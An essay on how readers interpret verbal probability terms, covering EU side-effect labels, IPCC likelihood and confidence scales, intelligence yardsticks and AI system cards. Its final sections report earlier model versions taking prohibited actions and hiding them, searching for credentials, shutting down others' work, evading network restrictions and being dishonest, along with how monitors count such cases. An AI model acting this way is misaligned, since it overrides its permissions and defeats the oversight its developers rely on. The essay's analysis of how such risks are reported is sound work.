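Doctors often avoid numbers because they think patients will not understand them. Andreadis and colleagues mention a survey in which only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. In another, family doctors described the risk of heart disease with numbers or charts in 27% of visits and with words alone in the rest.

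Patients mostly want numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups for which the review reports preferences, between 54 and 95% preferred numbers, either alone or with words. In the other two, slightly more than half preferred words. Some of the majorities for numbers depend on counting people who wanted both. Among 210 cancer patients in one study, for example, 16% chose numbers alone, 28% words alone and 38% both. These preferences don't show that patients understand the numbers, and the studies seldom recorded enough about their participants to show whether education made a difference.

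Speakers also use words instead of numbers for their own benefit, because a word takes less effort and using one doesn't suggest more knowledge than they have. *Talking probabilities*, by Renooij and Witteman, concerns computer systems that reason with probabilities and need a great many of them from experts. The experts didn't like giving numbers, so the researchers looked for a way to use verbal expressions as well.

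A forecast in words is also harder to prove wrong. If a forecaster says "70%" a hundred times, anyone can check whether the event happened about 70 times, but "may well" gives no figure to check against. Beyth-Marom suspected that some people prefer words for this reason, and Kent accused the analysts he called poets of using such phrases to "say something without saying it". The poets replied that an exact figure would look silly when the evidence is thin. That objection has some merit against "37%" but little against "between 20 and 50%", because a range shows both the odds and how unsure the speaker is.

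### The European terms for side effects

The harshest test of official definitions began in 1998, when the European Commission gave fixed meanings to the words that describe side effects in medicine leaflets. The table sets these beside the average readings that Andreadis and colleagues calculated from studies of laypeople:

| Term | Official meaning | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% |
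| Common | 1 to 10% | 59% |
| Uncommon | 0.1 to 1% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.01 to 0.1% | 10% |
| Very rare | Less than 0.01% | No pooled figure |

On average, readers take "rare" to mean a frequency a hundred times the upper limit of its official range. They interpret "very common" and "common" almost identically, although the official ranges don't overlap.

The British researchers Dianne Berry, Peter Knapp and Theo Raynor were among the first to test how readers understood the terms. Their paper *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reported four studies of more than 750 people, who estimated the chance of a side effect from either a word or a number. They found that the words led to "gross overestimation of risk". Their *Communicating risk of medication side effects* (2003) reported two further experiments on the official terms.

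Most of this work used imaginary prescriptions, but the three researchers also tested 120 heart patients who were taking statins. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put the chance at 34% on average, while those who read the true figure of 2.5% put it at 8%. Patients who read that pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, was "rare" put the chance at 18% on average, while those who read 0.04% put it at 2%.

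Giving patients numbers lowered their estimates considerably, but the average of 2% was still about 50 times the stated 0.04%. This average may understate how well the patients read the figure, because only about 30 of them saw it, and a single answer of 60% would have been enough to raise the average to 2%. A single extreme answer can't explain the average of 18%, which would require many high answers.

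*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials, including those by Berry, Knapp and Raynor. On average, readers given words estimated the risk of "common" side effects about 35 percentage points higher than readers given numbers, and the risk of "rare" ones about 10 points higher. Readers given numbers were also more satisfied and said they would be more willing to take the medicine. Even so, in the trials that reported accuracy, only 9 to 50% of people in the groups given numbers gave the correct figure. All ten trials came from two groups of British researchers with many members in common, and nearly all involved a hypothetical medicine, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their exact size.

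A survey of 1,003 adults in England, which Yang and colleagues also cover, suggests why five bands were too many. About 84% of respondents thought a "very common" mild side effect would happen to more than one person in ten, and 81% thought the same of a "common" one. Many readers seem to take such words to mean only that something probably will happen or probably won't.

Readers do better when they are given a number and have to choose the word. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, patients saw a frequency and chose which of the five official words described it. For a side effect that happens to 1 person in 200, 45% chose "common" and 29% chose the official answer, "uncommon". For 1 in 4,000, the most popular answer was "uncommon" instead of "rare". These answers are wrong by one band, whereas readers who go from word to number are often wrong by a factor of ten or more. One likely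 reason is that the patients could see from the list that "common" was not the top of the scale, while someone who reads "common" by itself in a leaflet has only everyday English to go by.

In everyday English, something "common" happens often, and few people would use the word, as the Commission did, for an event that affects at most one person in ten. Kent's definitions were much closer to ordinary use. He set "probable" at 75%, and laypeople in the health studies, who hadn't seen his chart, put it at 70% on average. The failure of the European terms therefore shows that readers won't adopt a meaning far from the one they already have, but not that official definitions never work.

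For very small chances, though, there may be no better word. Büchter and colleagues looked for one in studies of other expressions. In one study, the terms people took to mean the smallest chances were "rarely", at 7.5%, and "almost never", at 9.9%. If even "almost never" suggests one time in ten, a writer who means one in a thousand has to use a number, whether in a leaflet or in a system card that now says "rare instances".

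One compromise, which European guidance now recommends, is to print the word and the number together. Knapp and two colleagues tested this with 339 people, using a leaflet for the cancer drug paclitaxel. Yang and colleagues report that the combination produced higher estimates than the number alone for every side effect in the trial, although only four of the differences were statistically significant. The word apparently still raised readers' estimates when the correct figure was next to it. Knapp acknowledged in the University of York's *Judging the risk of medicine* (2015) that this was a single study of one medicine with participants recruited online. The trial also compared the combination only with numbers, so it can't show whether readers are better off with both than with the word alone.

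People's numerical estimates may matter less than these studies assume. *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?* found that the number a person assigned to an official term had little if any bearing on whether that person expected to suffer the side effect. Yet 45% of respondents thought a "common" side effect likely or very likely, compared with 6% for a "rare" one. The words do affect what readers expect, but perhaps because readers use them to sort risks into those worth worrying about and those they can ignore, without thinking of a percentage.

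## The IPCC's calibrated language and how well readers follow it

The European terms for side effects failed partly because their official meanings were so far from ordinary English. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 governments, chose meanings much closer to everyday use. Psychologists have tested its terms on thousands of readers in two dozen countries. Even when the definition was printed next to the term, more than half of readers' estimates fell outside the defined range.

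### The two scales

IPCC authors express uncertainty on two scales, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true, and confidence is a judgment about the strength of the evidence for a finding. The current definitions come from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

| Likelihood term | Chance |
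|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Extremely likely | 95 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0 to 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

Seven of these terms are standard, and the other three, "extremely likely", "more likely than not" and "extremely unlikely", are for occasional use. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The IPCC also intends the boundaries to be "fuzzy", so 65% isn't clearly too low for "likely".

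The IPCC expresses confidence in words, without percentages, on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". Author teams choose a level after rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rating scientific agreement as low, medium or high. Stronger evidence and wider agreement should generally mean more confidence, but no formula connects the ratings to the levels, so two teams could give the same ratings and choose different levels.

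On the IPCC's separate scales for likelihood and confidence, two people can give the same likelihood with different confidence. For example, someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but only the person who tossed it has good evidence for that figure.

The scale authors may use depends on how much they know. If scientists understand a process poorly, authors rate only the evidence and agreement, as in "limited evidence, medium agreement". If they know the direction or rough size of a change, they add a confidence level where they can. They use likelihood terms once they can give a range or a probability from statistics, models or expert judgment. If they can determine a full probability distribution, they should publish it.

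Authors should normally call an event "very likely" only if they have high or very high confidence in that estimate, and they then don't have to mention the confidence level. An informed reader can therefore infer from "very likely" alone that the evidence is good, but a nonexpert has no way of knowing this. Authors should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. They may state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, if the evidence for it is overwhelming. Where the information is good enough, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range, such as 90 to 95%, to the terms in their table.

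### How a chapter team chooses a term

A team should decide early which findings will need a collective judgment and how to reach it. Groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members write down their own estimates before discussing them. They also warn teams not to cling to earlier figures. In 1997 the researcher Jeroen van der Sluijs had already observed that the IPCC's range for future temperature change had stayed fairly constant even as new evidence arrived.

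The team must also write a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the evidence and agreement led to the finding. Anyone who doubts a term in the summary can, in principle, follow it back to this passage.

Other people then examine the wording. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026) describes a process of three to four years in which the lead authors meet four times, for a week each time. Outside experts comment on one draft, experts and governments comment on the next, and the authors have to answer every comment. Finally, government delegates approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line. Politicians and journalists who read any of the report mostly read this summary.

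One finding from the fifth assessment shows how the scales work together. It concerns equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, quote the finding in full. The authors drew on three kinds of evidence: observed climate change, climate models together with studies of feedbacks (processes that amplify or dampen warming), and traces of ancient climates. This evidence allowed them to give a range, so they could use likelihood terms. They made three statements:

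| Climate sensitivity | Likelihood term | Meaning | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1.5 and 4.5 °C | Likely | At least a 66% chance | High |
| Below 1 °C | Extremely unlikely | At most a 5% chance | High |
| Above 6 °C | Very unlikely | At most a 10% chance | Medium |

A reader who knows the scales can tell that as much as a third of the probability may lie outside the main range. Such a reader can also tell that the authors could almost rule out a very low figure but were less able to rule out a very high one, and that the evidence for that upper limit was weaker. They had to write "medium confidence" because a likelihood term alone would have implied high confidence. The last row therefore matters most to someone planning for the worst case. A reader who doesn't know the scales will probably remember little more than "1.5 to 4.5 degrees".

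### From Moss and Schneider to the seventh assessment

The IPCC published its first report in 1990. Only Working Group I, which covers physical science, used uncertainty language in that report, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a critical study of the IPCC. Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, added statements of confidence in the second report.

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third report. They proposed a seven-step procedure for authors that included identifying the sources of uncertainty, documenting the range and distribution of each uncertain quantity, and deciding how precise they could be. The lead authors adopted only some of this. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* explains that they settled on a simpler system of seven terms with fixed ranges, partly because experts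 who can't agree on a number may still agree on a word. The ranges did not overlap in that version, with "likely" meaning 66 to 90% and "very likely" meaning 90 to 99%.

Working Group III, which covers ways to limit climate change, did not adopt the guidance. For the fourth report, in 2007, each group could choose its own approach, and the likelihood table gave open-ended ranges such as "more than 66%". An independent review in 2010 recommended that all three groups adopt Working Group III's ratings of evidence and agreement. The 2010 guidance note combined these with the confidence and likelihood scales. It also encouraged authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. In the fourth report, authors had left the rapid flow of polar ice sheets out of their assessment, although they noted the omission.

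In 2017, several of the people who wrote the 2010 note suggested replacing its confidence levels with five unranked descriptions of scientific understanding ("limited", "emerging", "medium", "divergent" and "robust") and leaving the likelihood terms alone. The sixth assessment still used the 2010 note and kept the confidence levels.

Experts could review the first draft of Working Group I's report for the seventh assessment from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). The assessment's planners do not seem to regard uncertainty language as a pressing problem. It isn't among the 12 topics, from finance to tipping points, that the IPCC (2025) lists as cutting across the working groups. In February 2026, Skea and colleagues still cited the 2010 note when they explained confidence statements to participants in two IPCC workshops. One workshop was to consider whether systematic reviews could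 strengthen the assessment of uncertainty, which might change how authors choose a term without changing what it means to a reader.

### Tests on readers

Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag ran one of the first tests of the IPCC's terms, with 152 science students in Boston, and reported it in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*. Half of the students played weather forecasters, who learned that an event had a 10% chance and picked one of the IPCC's terms to describe it. The other half played television viewers, who heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and picked one of the IPCC's probability ranges. In each half, some students considered a powerful hurricane and others considered a few flakes of early snow.

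The forecasters tended to use stronger words for the hurricane than for the snow, although the chance was the same. The viewers gave the hurricane lower odds, most often answering 1 to 10%, compared with 10 to 33% for the snow. Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate the chance of a disaster and listeners correct for it. A fixed scale stops the exaggeration, but listeners who keep correcting for it will underestimate the worst dangers. Other experiments have found that severity raises readers' estimates, so the direction of this error is uncertain.

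Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences and gave a best estimate of the probability the IPCC's authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values they could have meant. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range next to every probability term, with one group given the IPCC's own ranges and the other given narrower ones.

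| Term | IPCC's range | Answers fully inside the range, no key | Answers fully inside the range, key available | Median best estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median best estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3% | 6% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 8% | 16% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9% | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5% | 8% | 33% | 17% |

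The percentages for answers fully inside the range understate how well the volunteers understood the terms. An answer counted only if both its lowest and highest values fell inside the IPCC's range, so taking "very likely" to mean 85 to 99% didn't count. Most answers overlapped with the intended range. But with or without the key, about half of the volunteers thought that even the lowest chance "very unlikely" could mean was above 10%, which put their answers entirely outside the IPCC's range. A quarter also put "very likely" below 70%.

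Some of the trouble with "very unlikely" may come from the wording of the test sentences. To test each term equally often, Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four of them with negative terms. In one, heatwaves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent, and a hurried reader who missed the "not" would have given a high number. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Never Say "Not"* (2011) and found that negative wording made the volunteers' judgments worse.

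Printing a range in the sentence helped more reliably than offering a key. The proportion of best estimates outside the IPCC's range fell from 53% to 41%. Half of the volunteers who saw a range in the sentence put the terms in the wrong order at least once, for example by giving "likely" a higher number than "very likely", compared with 64% of those who saw no numbers there.

A campus sample can't represent the public, so Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012) repeated the comparison with a national sample of Americans. Estimates were again too close to 50%. People's attitudes to climate change made a difference in the national sample, though they had made no consistent difference in the Illinois experiment. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that interpretations varied with ideology, party and attitudes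 to the environment. Printing the numerical ranges improved understanding regardless of people's views.

The largest test, published in 2014, had 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results for an IPCC meeting on communication. Almost 11,000 people gave valid responses to eight IPCC sentences. Some read the sentences as the IPCC prints them and had its table of definitions. Others saw the range next to each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people thought the probabilities were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

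| Term | Estimates inside the IPCC's range, separate key | Estimates inside the IPCC's range, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

Printing the range in the sentence roughly doubled the success rate for the two extreme terms. It also led readers of different languages to understand each term more similarly, which matters because governments all over the world use the reports. But even with the range in view, 68% of estimates for "very unlikely" fell outside it, as did 52% for "likely", the term with the best results of the four.

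It is hard to tell how serious these errors were, because an estimate of 88% for "very likely" counts as a miss just as 50% does. In the 2009 experiment, the median estimate for "very likely" with printed numbers was exactly 90%, so many of the misses may have been small. Disagreement with the science doesn't obviously explain them, at least in 2009, because the volunteers had to say what the authors meant, not what they themselves believed. Perhaps some people treated the printed range as a hint and averaged it with their own sense of the word.

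In 2019, Wintle and colleagues tested ways of displaying definitions from the US intelligence agencies' scale of probability terms with 924 participants. Readers' interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time without definitions and 66% of the time when the range followed the term in brackets. Showing the definitions in a table that opened with a click, or in a note that appeared when the mouse was over the word, was not substantially better than giving no definitions. This agrees with the climate experiments and suggests that most readers won't look up a definition, even when it is easy to find.

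### Tests on the authors

Even the people who write IPCC reports may not interpret the terms correctly. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts working on the sixth assessment and its special reports, and asked them what range of probabilities best fitted a likelihood term combined with a confidence level.

| Combination | Experts' ranges that fell inside the IPCC's range |
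|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Officially, "likely" means 66 to 100% at any confidence level, but the experts moved their ranges towards 50% when the confidence was only medium. This is natural, because weaker evidence is a reason to be less sure. But if authors interpret the terms this way, a likelihood in a published report may already include some of the doubt that the confidence level is supposed to express separately.

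The experts also departed from the rules for assigning confidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors are supposed to report those two ratings without a confidence level, but only 12% of the experts declined to give one.

Familiarity with the guidance and use of it varied by field. Among physical scientists, 81% followed it always or very frequently, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. The physical scientists' figure comes from only 16 people, and experts interested in the subject may have been more willing to respond. Even so, if many authors do not reproduce the definitions, it is unreasonable to expect the public to.

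### A scale built from readers' own usage

Ho and colleagues set the ranges to match what readers already meant by the words, instead of teaching readers the official ranges. They used data from the roughly 340 American participants in the international study, who had given a lowest value, a highest value and a best estimate for each of four terms presented outside any sentence.

The researchers derived ranges from these numbers in two ways. The peak value method uses only the best estimates. For two neighbouring terms, such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", they plotted how many people gave each number and put the boundary where the two curves crossed. The membership function method uses all three numbers to draw each person's membership curve for a term. They then averaged these curves across people and assigned each probability to the term whose average curve was highest there.

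| Term | IPCC's range | Peak value method | Membership function method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 65 to 100% | 75 to 100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 45 to 65% | 40 to 75% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15 to 45% | 15 to 40% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0 to 15% | 0 to 15% |

They then checked the new ranges against the answers of British and Australian participants, who had read the IPCC's sentences with the IPCC's own table available but had never seen the new ranges. The new ranges fitted the answers better. Only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell inside the IPCC's ranges, compared with 50% and 45% for the membership function ranges and 44% and 41% for the peak value ranges.

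The new ranges match readers' interpretations better partly because "very likely" now covers 25 or 35 percentage points instead of ten, but the wider range also tells readers less. A government deciding how high to build a sea wall would want to know whether a flood has a 76% or a 98% chance, and both are "very likely" on the new scale.

The new range for "likely" also starts at 40 or 45%, so an event with less than an even chance of happening could be called "likely". This is probably because the scale has only four terms and none for the middle. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges depend on the number of terms and on whether one of them covers the centre. They recommend building a separate scale for each field and its readers.

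Their second study was about intelligence analysis. Decades after Sherman Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence each had an official scale, and the two scales defined every term differently. "Very likely" meant 80 to 95% on the US scale and 75 to 85% on the British one. The British scale also had gaps, with no term for a chance between 85 and 90%.

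Thirty-four Canadian intelligence analysts rated how well each of eight phrases fitted 11 probabilities, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Researchers used the ratings to build two new scales, which they tested on 27 British analysts. The membership function scale matched 79% of the British analysts' judgments, and the peak value scale matched 58%. The official British scale matched 56% and the American one 53%. For most terms, the British analysts' judgments were closer to the American scale than to the British one.

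These are small groups of professionals who share training and vocabulary, which may be why the membership function scale did so much better with them than with the public. The Canadian analysts also gave nearly the same meaning to "very likely" and "almost certainly", though both official scales separate them. When the researchers cut their own list to five terms, the American scale performed about as well as theirs on those terms. A short list seems to avoid many of the mistakes that come with a long one, but it leaves out words for the very high and very low chances that may matter most.

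Budescu took these results to the IPCC in 2016. He recommended keeping the seven standard terms, changing their boundaries to match public usage, removing the overlaps and always printing a range beside the term. Authors with good evidence could narrow the range, for example to "likely (65 to 75%)". Narrower ranges had made the 2009 volunteers' own estimates more precise. The IPCC still uses the 2010 definitions, so it has not changed the boundaries or removed the overlaps.

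### Criticisms of the system

The IPCC's probability ranges overlap, so an outcome described as "likely" may also be "very likely". This could mislead readers, because in conversation a speaker who says "likely" suggests that the stronger term doesn't apply. The overlap lets authors say that a chance is above 66% without also claiming that it is below 90%, which they sometimes have no evidence for. Readers need to know whether "likely" includes chances above 90%, and a printed range would show them.

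A more damaging complaint is that people confuse likelihood with confidence. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* lists "improving the distinction" between the two measures as one of the 2010 note's goals. Ten years later, in *Confident, Likely, or Both?*, Janzwood (2020) reported that critics still found the distinctions unclear and that some of the authors he interviewed treated the two scales as interchangeable. Merging the scales would remove the confusion, but it would also hide the difference between a well-supported estimate of 50% and a guess. The 2017 proposal to speak of "scientific understanding" might have been a better solution, since few people would mistake "emerging" for a probability, but nobody seems to have tested it on readers.

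Herrando-Pérez and colleagues argue that the system makes the IPCC sound less certain than climate scientists are. They counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in Working Group I's part of the fifth assessment. The average confidence was medium and the average likelihood was "likely" (or "unlikely", which they treated as equally certain). In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower. The strongest terms on either scale made up at most 8% of the total in each of the report's main components. The researchers blame the guidance's instruction to report every source of uncertainty, as well as the complexity of the subject and pressure from political opponents.

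The count of qualifiers is limited evidence of excessive caution, because authors may state the best-established findings as plain facts, which the count leaves out. Many of the remaining findings concern difficult details, such as regional forecasts, where medium confidence may be accurate. But the reader experiments make the complaint more serious. If an author chooses a cautious term and readers interpret it as closer to 50% than intended, they will think the finding is even weaker than the author stated.

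Critics also say that the terms make the reports harder to read. *Uncertainty* calls the result a "highly stylized language" that keeps out the wider audience the IPCC wants. Because the terms seem ordinary, nothing prompts a reader to look them up. The Summary for Policymakers defined them in a footnote, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Herrando-Pérez and colleagues cite research showing that the media often use the terms without these definitions. Printing a numerical range after each term would solve this, but it would make already dense sentences denser.

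The defence of the stylised language is that it lets governments compare findings from very different sciences and trace each one to its evidence. The language suits some sciences better than others. One expert surveyed by Kause and colleagues complained of "being shoehorned into" confidence language that doesn't fit research on human choices and values. *Uncertainty* raises the related worry that knowledge authors can't rate on the scales will not count as a "key finding", even if it would help people cope with climate change.

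The last objection is political. Any government's delegates can challenge a term when they approve the summary, and the scales give them something technical to argue about. *Uncertainty* describes the online session in July and August 2021 where governments approved Working Group I's summary for the sixth assessment. Saudi Arabia was the most persistent critic of the wording. Its delegates objected to the word "unequivocally" in a statement that humans had warmed the climate system. The authors insisted that this was a fact, and Saudi Arabia accepted the statement after delegates replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land". The Saudi delegates also opposed calling a cause "dominant" because the word isn't on the IPCC's scales, although their preferred word, "main", isn't either.

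German delegates, by contrast, asked why it was only "virtually certain", and not a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The authors explained that natural variation could temporarily hide the difference, and they kept the term.

In these exchanges the scales helped the authors as well as their critics. A government that wants a weaker term has to argue that the probability is lower, and the authors can point to their traceable account. Without definitions, delegates would still bargain over adjectives, but the authors would have less to support their wording. The scales don't prevent authors from leaving a finding out of the summary before the session begins, and Janzwood found that some consider doing so because they expect a fight over it. The finding may still appear in the main report, which governments don't approve line by line, but someone who reads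 only the summary won't know that it exists.

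## Whether a probability scale would work in system cards

Since 2024, AI safety researchers have discussed using the IPCC's likelihood terms in their public writing. Under the proposal, authors would give a number where they could. Where a word read more naturally, they would use an IPCC term followed by its range, as in "likely (66 to 100%)", so readers wouldn't have to look it up. Supporters point out that climate scientists have used these terms for more than twenty years on a subject as contentious as AI. They also suspect that many people who disagree with AI researchers are honestly confused about what the researchers claim.

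The main alternative is the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists the yardstick's seven terms, which officials tried to match to how an average reader understands them.

| IPCC term / British term | IPCC range | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99 to 100% | 95% to just under 100% |
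| Very likely / highly likely | 90 to 100% | 80 to 90% |
| Likely / likely | 66 to 100% | 55 to 75% |
| Unlikely / unlikely | 0 to 33% | 25 to 35% |
| Very unlikely / highly unlikely | 0 to 10% | 10 to 20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / remote chance | 0 to 1% | Just above 0 to 5% |

A 60% chance is "likely" on the British scale but not on the IPCC's, while a 95% chance is "likely" only on the IPCC's. The IPCC's "very unlikely" and the British "highly unlikely" sound like synonyms, but their ranges meet only at 10%. Kesselman's list, which some researchers prefer to either scale, puts "likely" at 56 to 70%. The IPCC's open-ended ranges suit authors who can give only a lower limit, but the choice of scale matters much less if authors always print the range.

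Both scales work worst for low probabilities, where AI developers need them most. The lowest British term covers everything up to about 5%, and the lowest IPCC term everything up to 1%. For catastrophe planners, a 1% chance of a catastrophe is very high. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year can be likely enough to include in Britain's national security risk assessment. That is a thousandth of 1%, but the IPCC scale uses the same term for both probabilities.

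Some scales go lower. A 2014 risk assessment by researchers at Imperial College London used "rare" for chances between one in a million and one in a hundred, and "ludicrously unlikely" for much smaller chances. But no reader could guess those ranges from the words. Even supporters of the IPCC's terms accept that very small chances probably need numbers.

### Three kinds of uncertainty in one document

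A likelihood scale also applies only when the author is stating a likelihood, and developers often aren't. The examples below come from the Mythos Preview card and from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion document about the danger from the model's own misconduct.

| What the wording expresses | Examples | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| How often something happened | "rare instances"; "very rare instances"; "a few dozen significant incidents" | Count the cases |
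| How much harm may follow | "very low but not negligible"; "low (with substantial uncertainty)" | No direct check, since the harm hasn't happened |
| How good the evidence is | "fairly confident"; "cannot rule them out definitively" | Examine the evidence |

Anthropic often prints a figure beside a frequency word, which is better practice than European medicine leaflets followed for years. But it uses "rare" for rates that differ by a factor of more than 50 and are measured in different units. The word describes attempts to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes, attempts to circumvent other restrictions in under 0.01% of completions, and concealed rule-breaking in under 0.001% of interactions. "Very rare" generally goes with smaller numbers, which is sensible. Anthropic uses it for dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002% of completions, but also for a kind of cheating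 for which it gives no rate, only a count of fewer than ten cases.

Percentages this small can still represent many events. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. If there were 300,000, a rate of 0.05% would mean 150 attempts to get around the network restrictions.

"Cannot rule out" is the least informative of these phrases. Anthropic uses it for attacks in which someone deliberately corrupts a model's training data. The phrase is true of any chance above zero, so it fits both a remote worry and a serious one. Under the UK government's common analytical standards, British analysts should avoid terms that imply a judgement without making clear what it is, such as saying that something "might" happen. If they use probability words from outside the yardstick, they must state and explain the meaning.

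"Fairly confident" could belong on a scale of probability or a scale of evidence quality. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model's misconduct came from trying to finish its tasks by unwanted means and not from a hidden goal. In ordinary English, this suggests odds of perhaps four to one, but on the IPCC's scales it would describe the quality of the evidence and imply no odds.

An official scale doesn't necessarily keep probability and frequency separate. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority, which fights fraud in England's health service, rates the probability of an event on a five-point scale. It describes an "unlikely" event both as one that it doesn't expect to happen and as one that it expects "at least annually", apparently combining a probability with a frequency.

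### How rare was the concealed rule-breaking?

The Mythos Preview card shows how this confusion can affect readers. Anthropic reports "a few rare instances" (under 0.001% of interactions) in which earlier versions of the model took prohibited actions and then tried to hide them. Two pages later, it reports "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal use.

Readers who remember the percentage will think the model almost never misbehaved, while those who remember the dozens may think it misbehaved constantly. Anthropic's staff first got wide access to the model on 24 February, six weeks before the card came out on 7 April. If "a few dozen" means about 36, Anthropic recorded nearly one significant incident a day in that time.

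Both statements can be true because they measure different things. The percentage covers only concealed rule-breaking. The few dozen incidents also include cases in which the model published internal material, searched for credentials or shut down other people's work, whether or not it concealed what it did. The percentage is also a share of all interactions, while the count is given without a total.

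A rate of under 0.001% means fewer than one case in 100,000. In a million interactions, that would be fewer than ten cases, and in 100 million it would be fewer than a thousand. Readers therefore need the total number of interactions, which the passage doesn't give. They also need to know what counts as an interaction, which might be one exchange of messages or a session in which the model works for hours.

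The choice of unit can greatly change the rate. Suppose a monitor finds ten cases in a million transcripts, each the record of a whole session, and every session contains 100 completions, or separate outputs from the model. The company could truthfully report a rate of 0.001% of transcripts or 0.00001% of completions. Anthropic uses interactions, completions, transcripts and training episodes at different points in the card. For concealment alone, it reports a rate under 0.001% of interactions and a rate below one in a million transcripts of Claude Code, its programming tool.

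The period a probability covers also matters. One in 100,000 is also the threshold in Britain's national risk assessment, where it means the chance of an event in a year, or one event every 100,000 years on average. If people used a model 100,000 times a day, a one in 100,000 chance of an incident per use would mean an average of one incident a day.

The rate also depends on where the company looked and how well. Anthropic's figure for Claude Code covers clear cases that an automated monitor found in internal use, and Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in settings with more opportunity for a cover-up. Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version of the model, a result that is more reassuring the more transcripts were checked. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* independent transcripts is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is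 about 3/*n*. Finding no cases in 30,000 transcripts would therefore be compatible with a rate of one in 10,000, even if the monitor never missed a case.

A clearer version of the passage might read as follows, with Anthropic filling in the blanks:

> Concealed rule-breaking means the model did something its instructions or permissions prohibited, then took a step that made this harder for people to notice. Between 24 February and [date], our monitor checked [number] transcripts of internal coding sessions with earlier versions of the model. It found [number] cases, or [number] per million transcripts. Staff found [number] more by other means. The monitor found none in [number] transcripts from the final version. In tests on known cases, the monitor catches about [number]%. Over the same period, we recorded [number] significant incidents of all kinds, of which [number] involved concealment.

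This version is much longer than the original sentence, and Anthropic might not want competitors to know how heavily its staff use an unreleased model. If so, it could round the totals to the nearest power of ten, which would still let readers distinguish five cases from five hundred. The passage no longer uses the word "rare" and doesn't need it. If the company wanted a word for its summary, it could define "rare" as fewer than one case in 10,000 transcripts and use it consistently. But laypeople on average take "rare" to mean about 10%, so the number would still have to appear beside the word.

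### What "very low" measures

Developers can't settle ratings of future harm by counting. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. In April 2026, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". A reader can tell from these ratings that the risk rose, but not whether it rose by 10% or tenfold.

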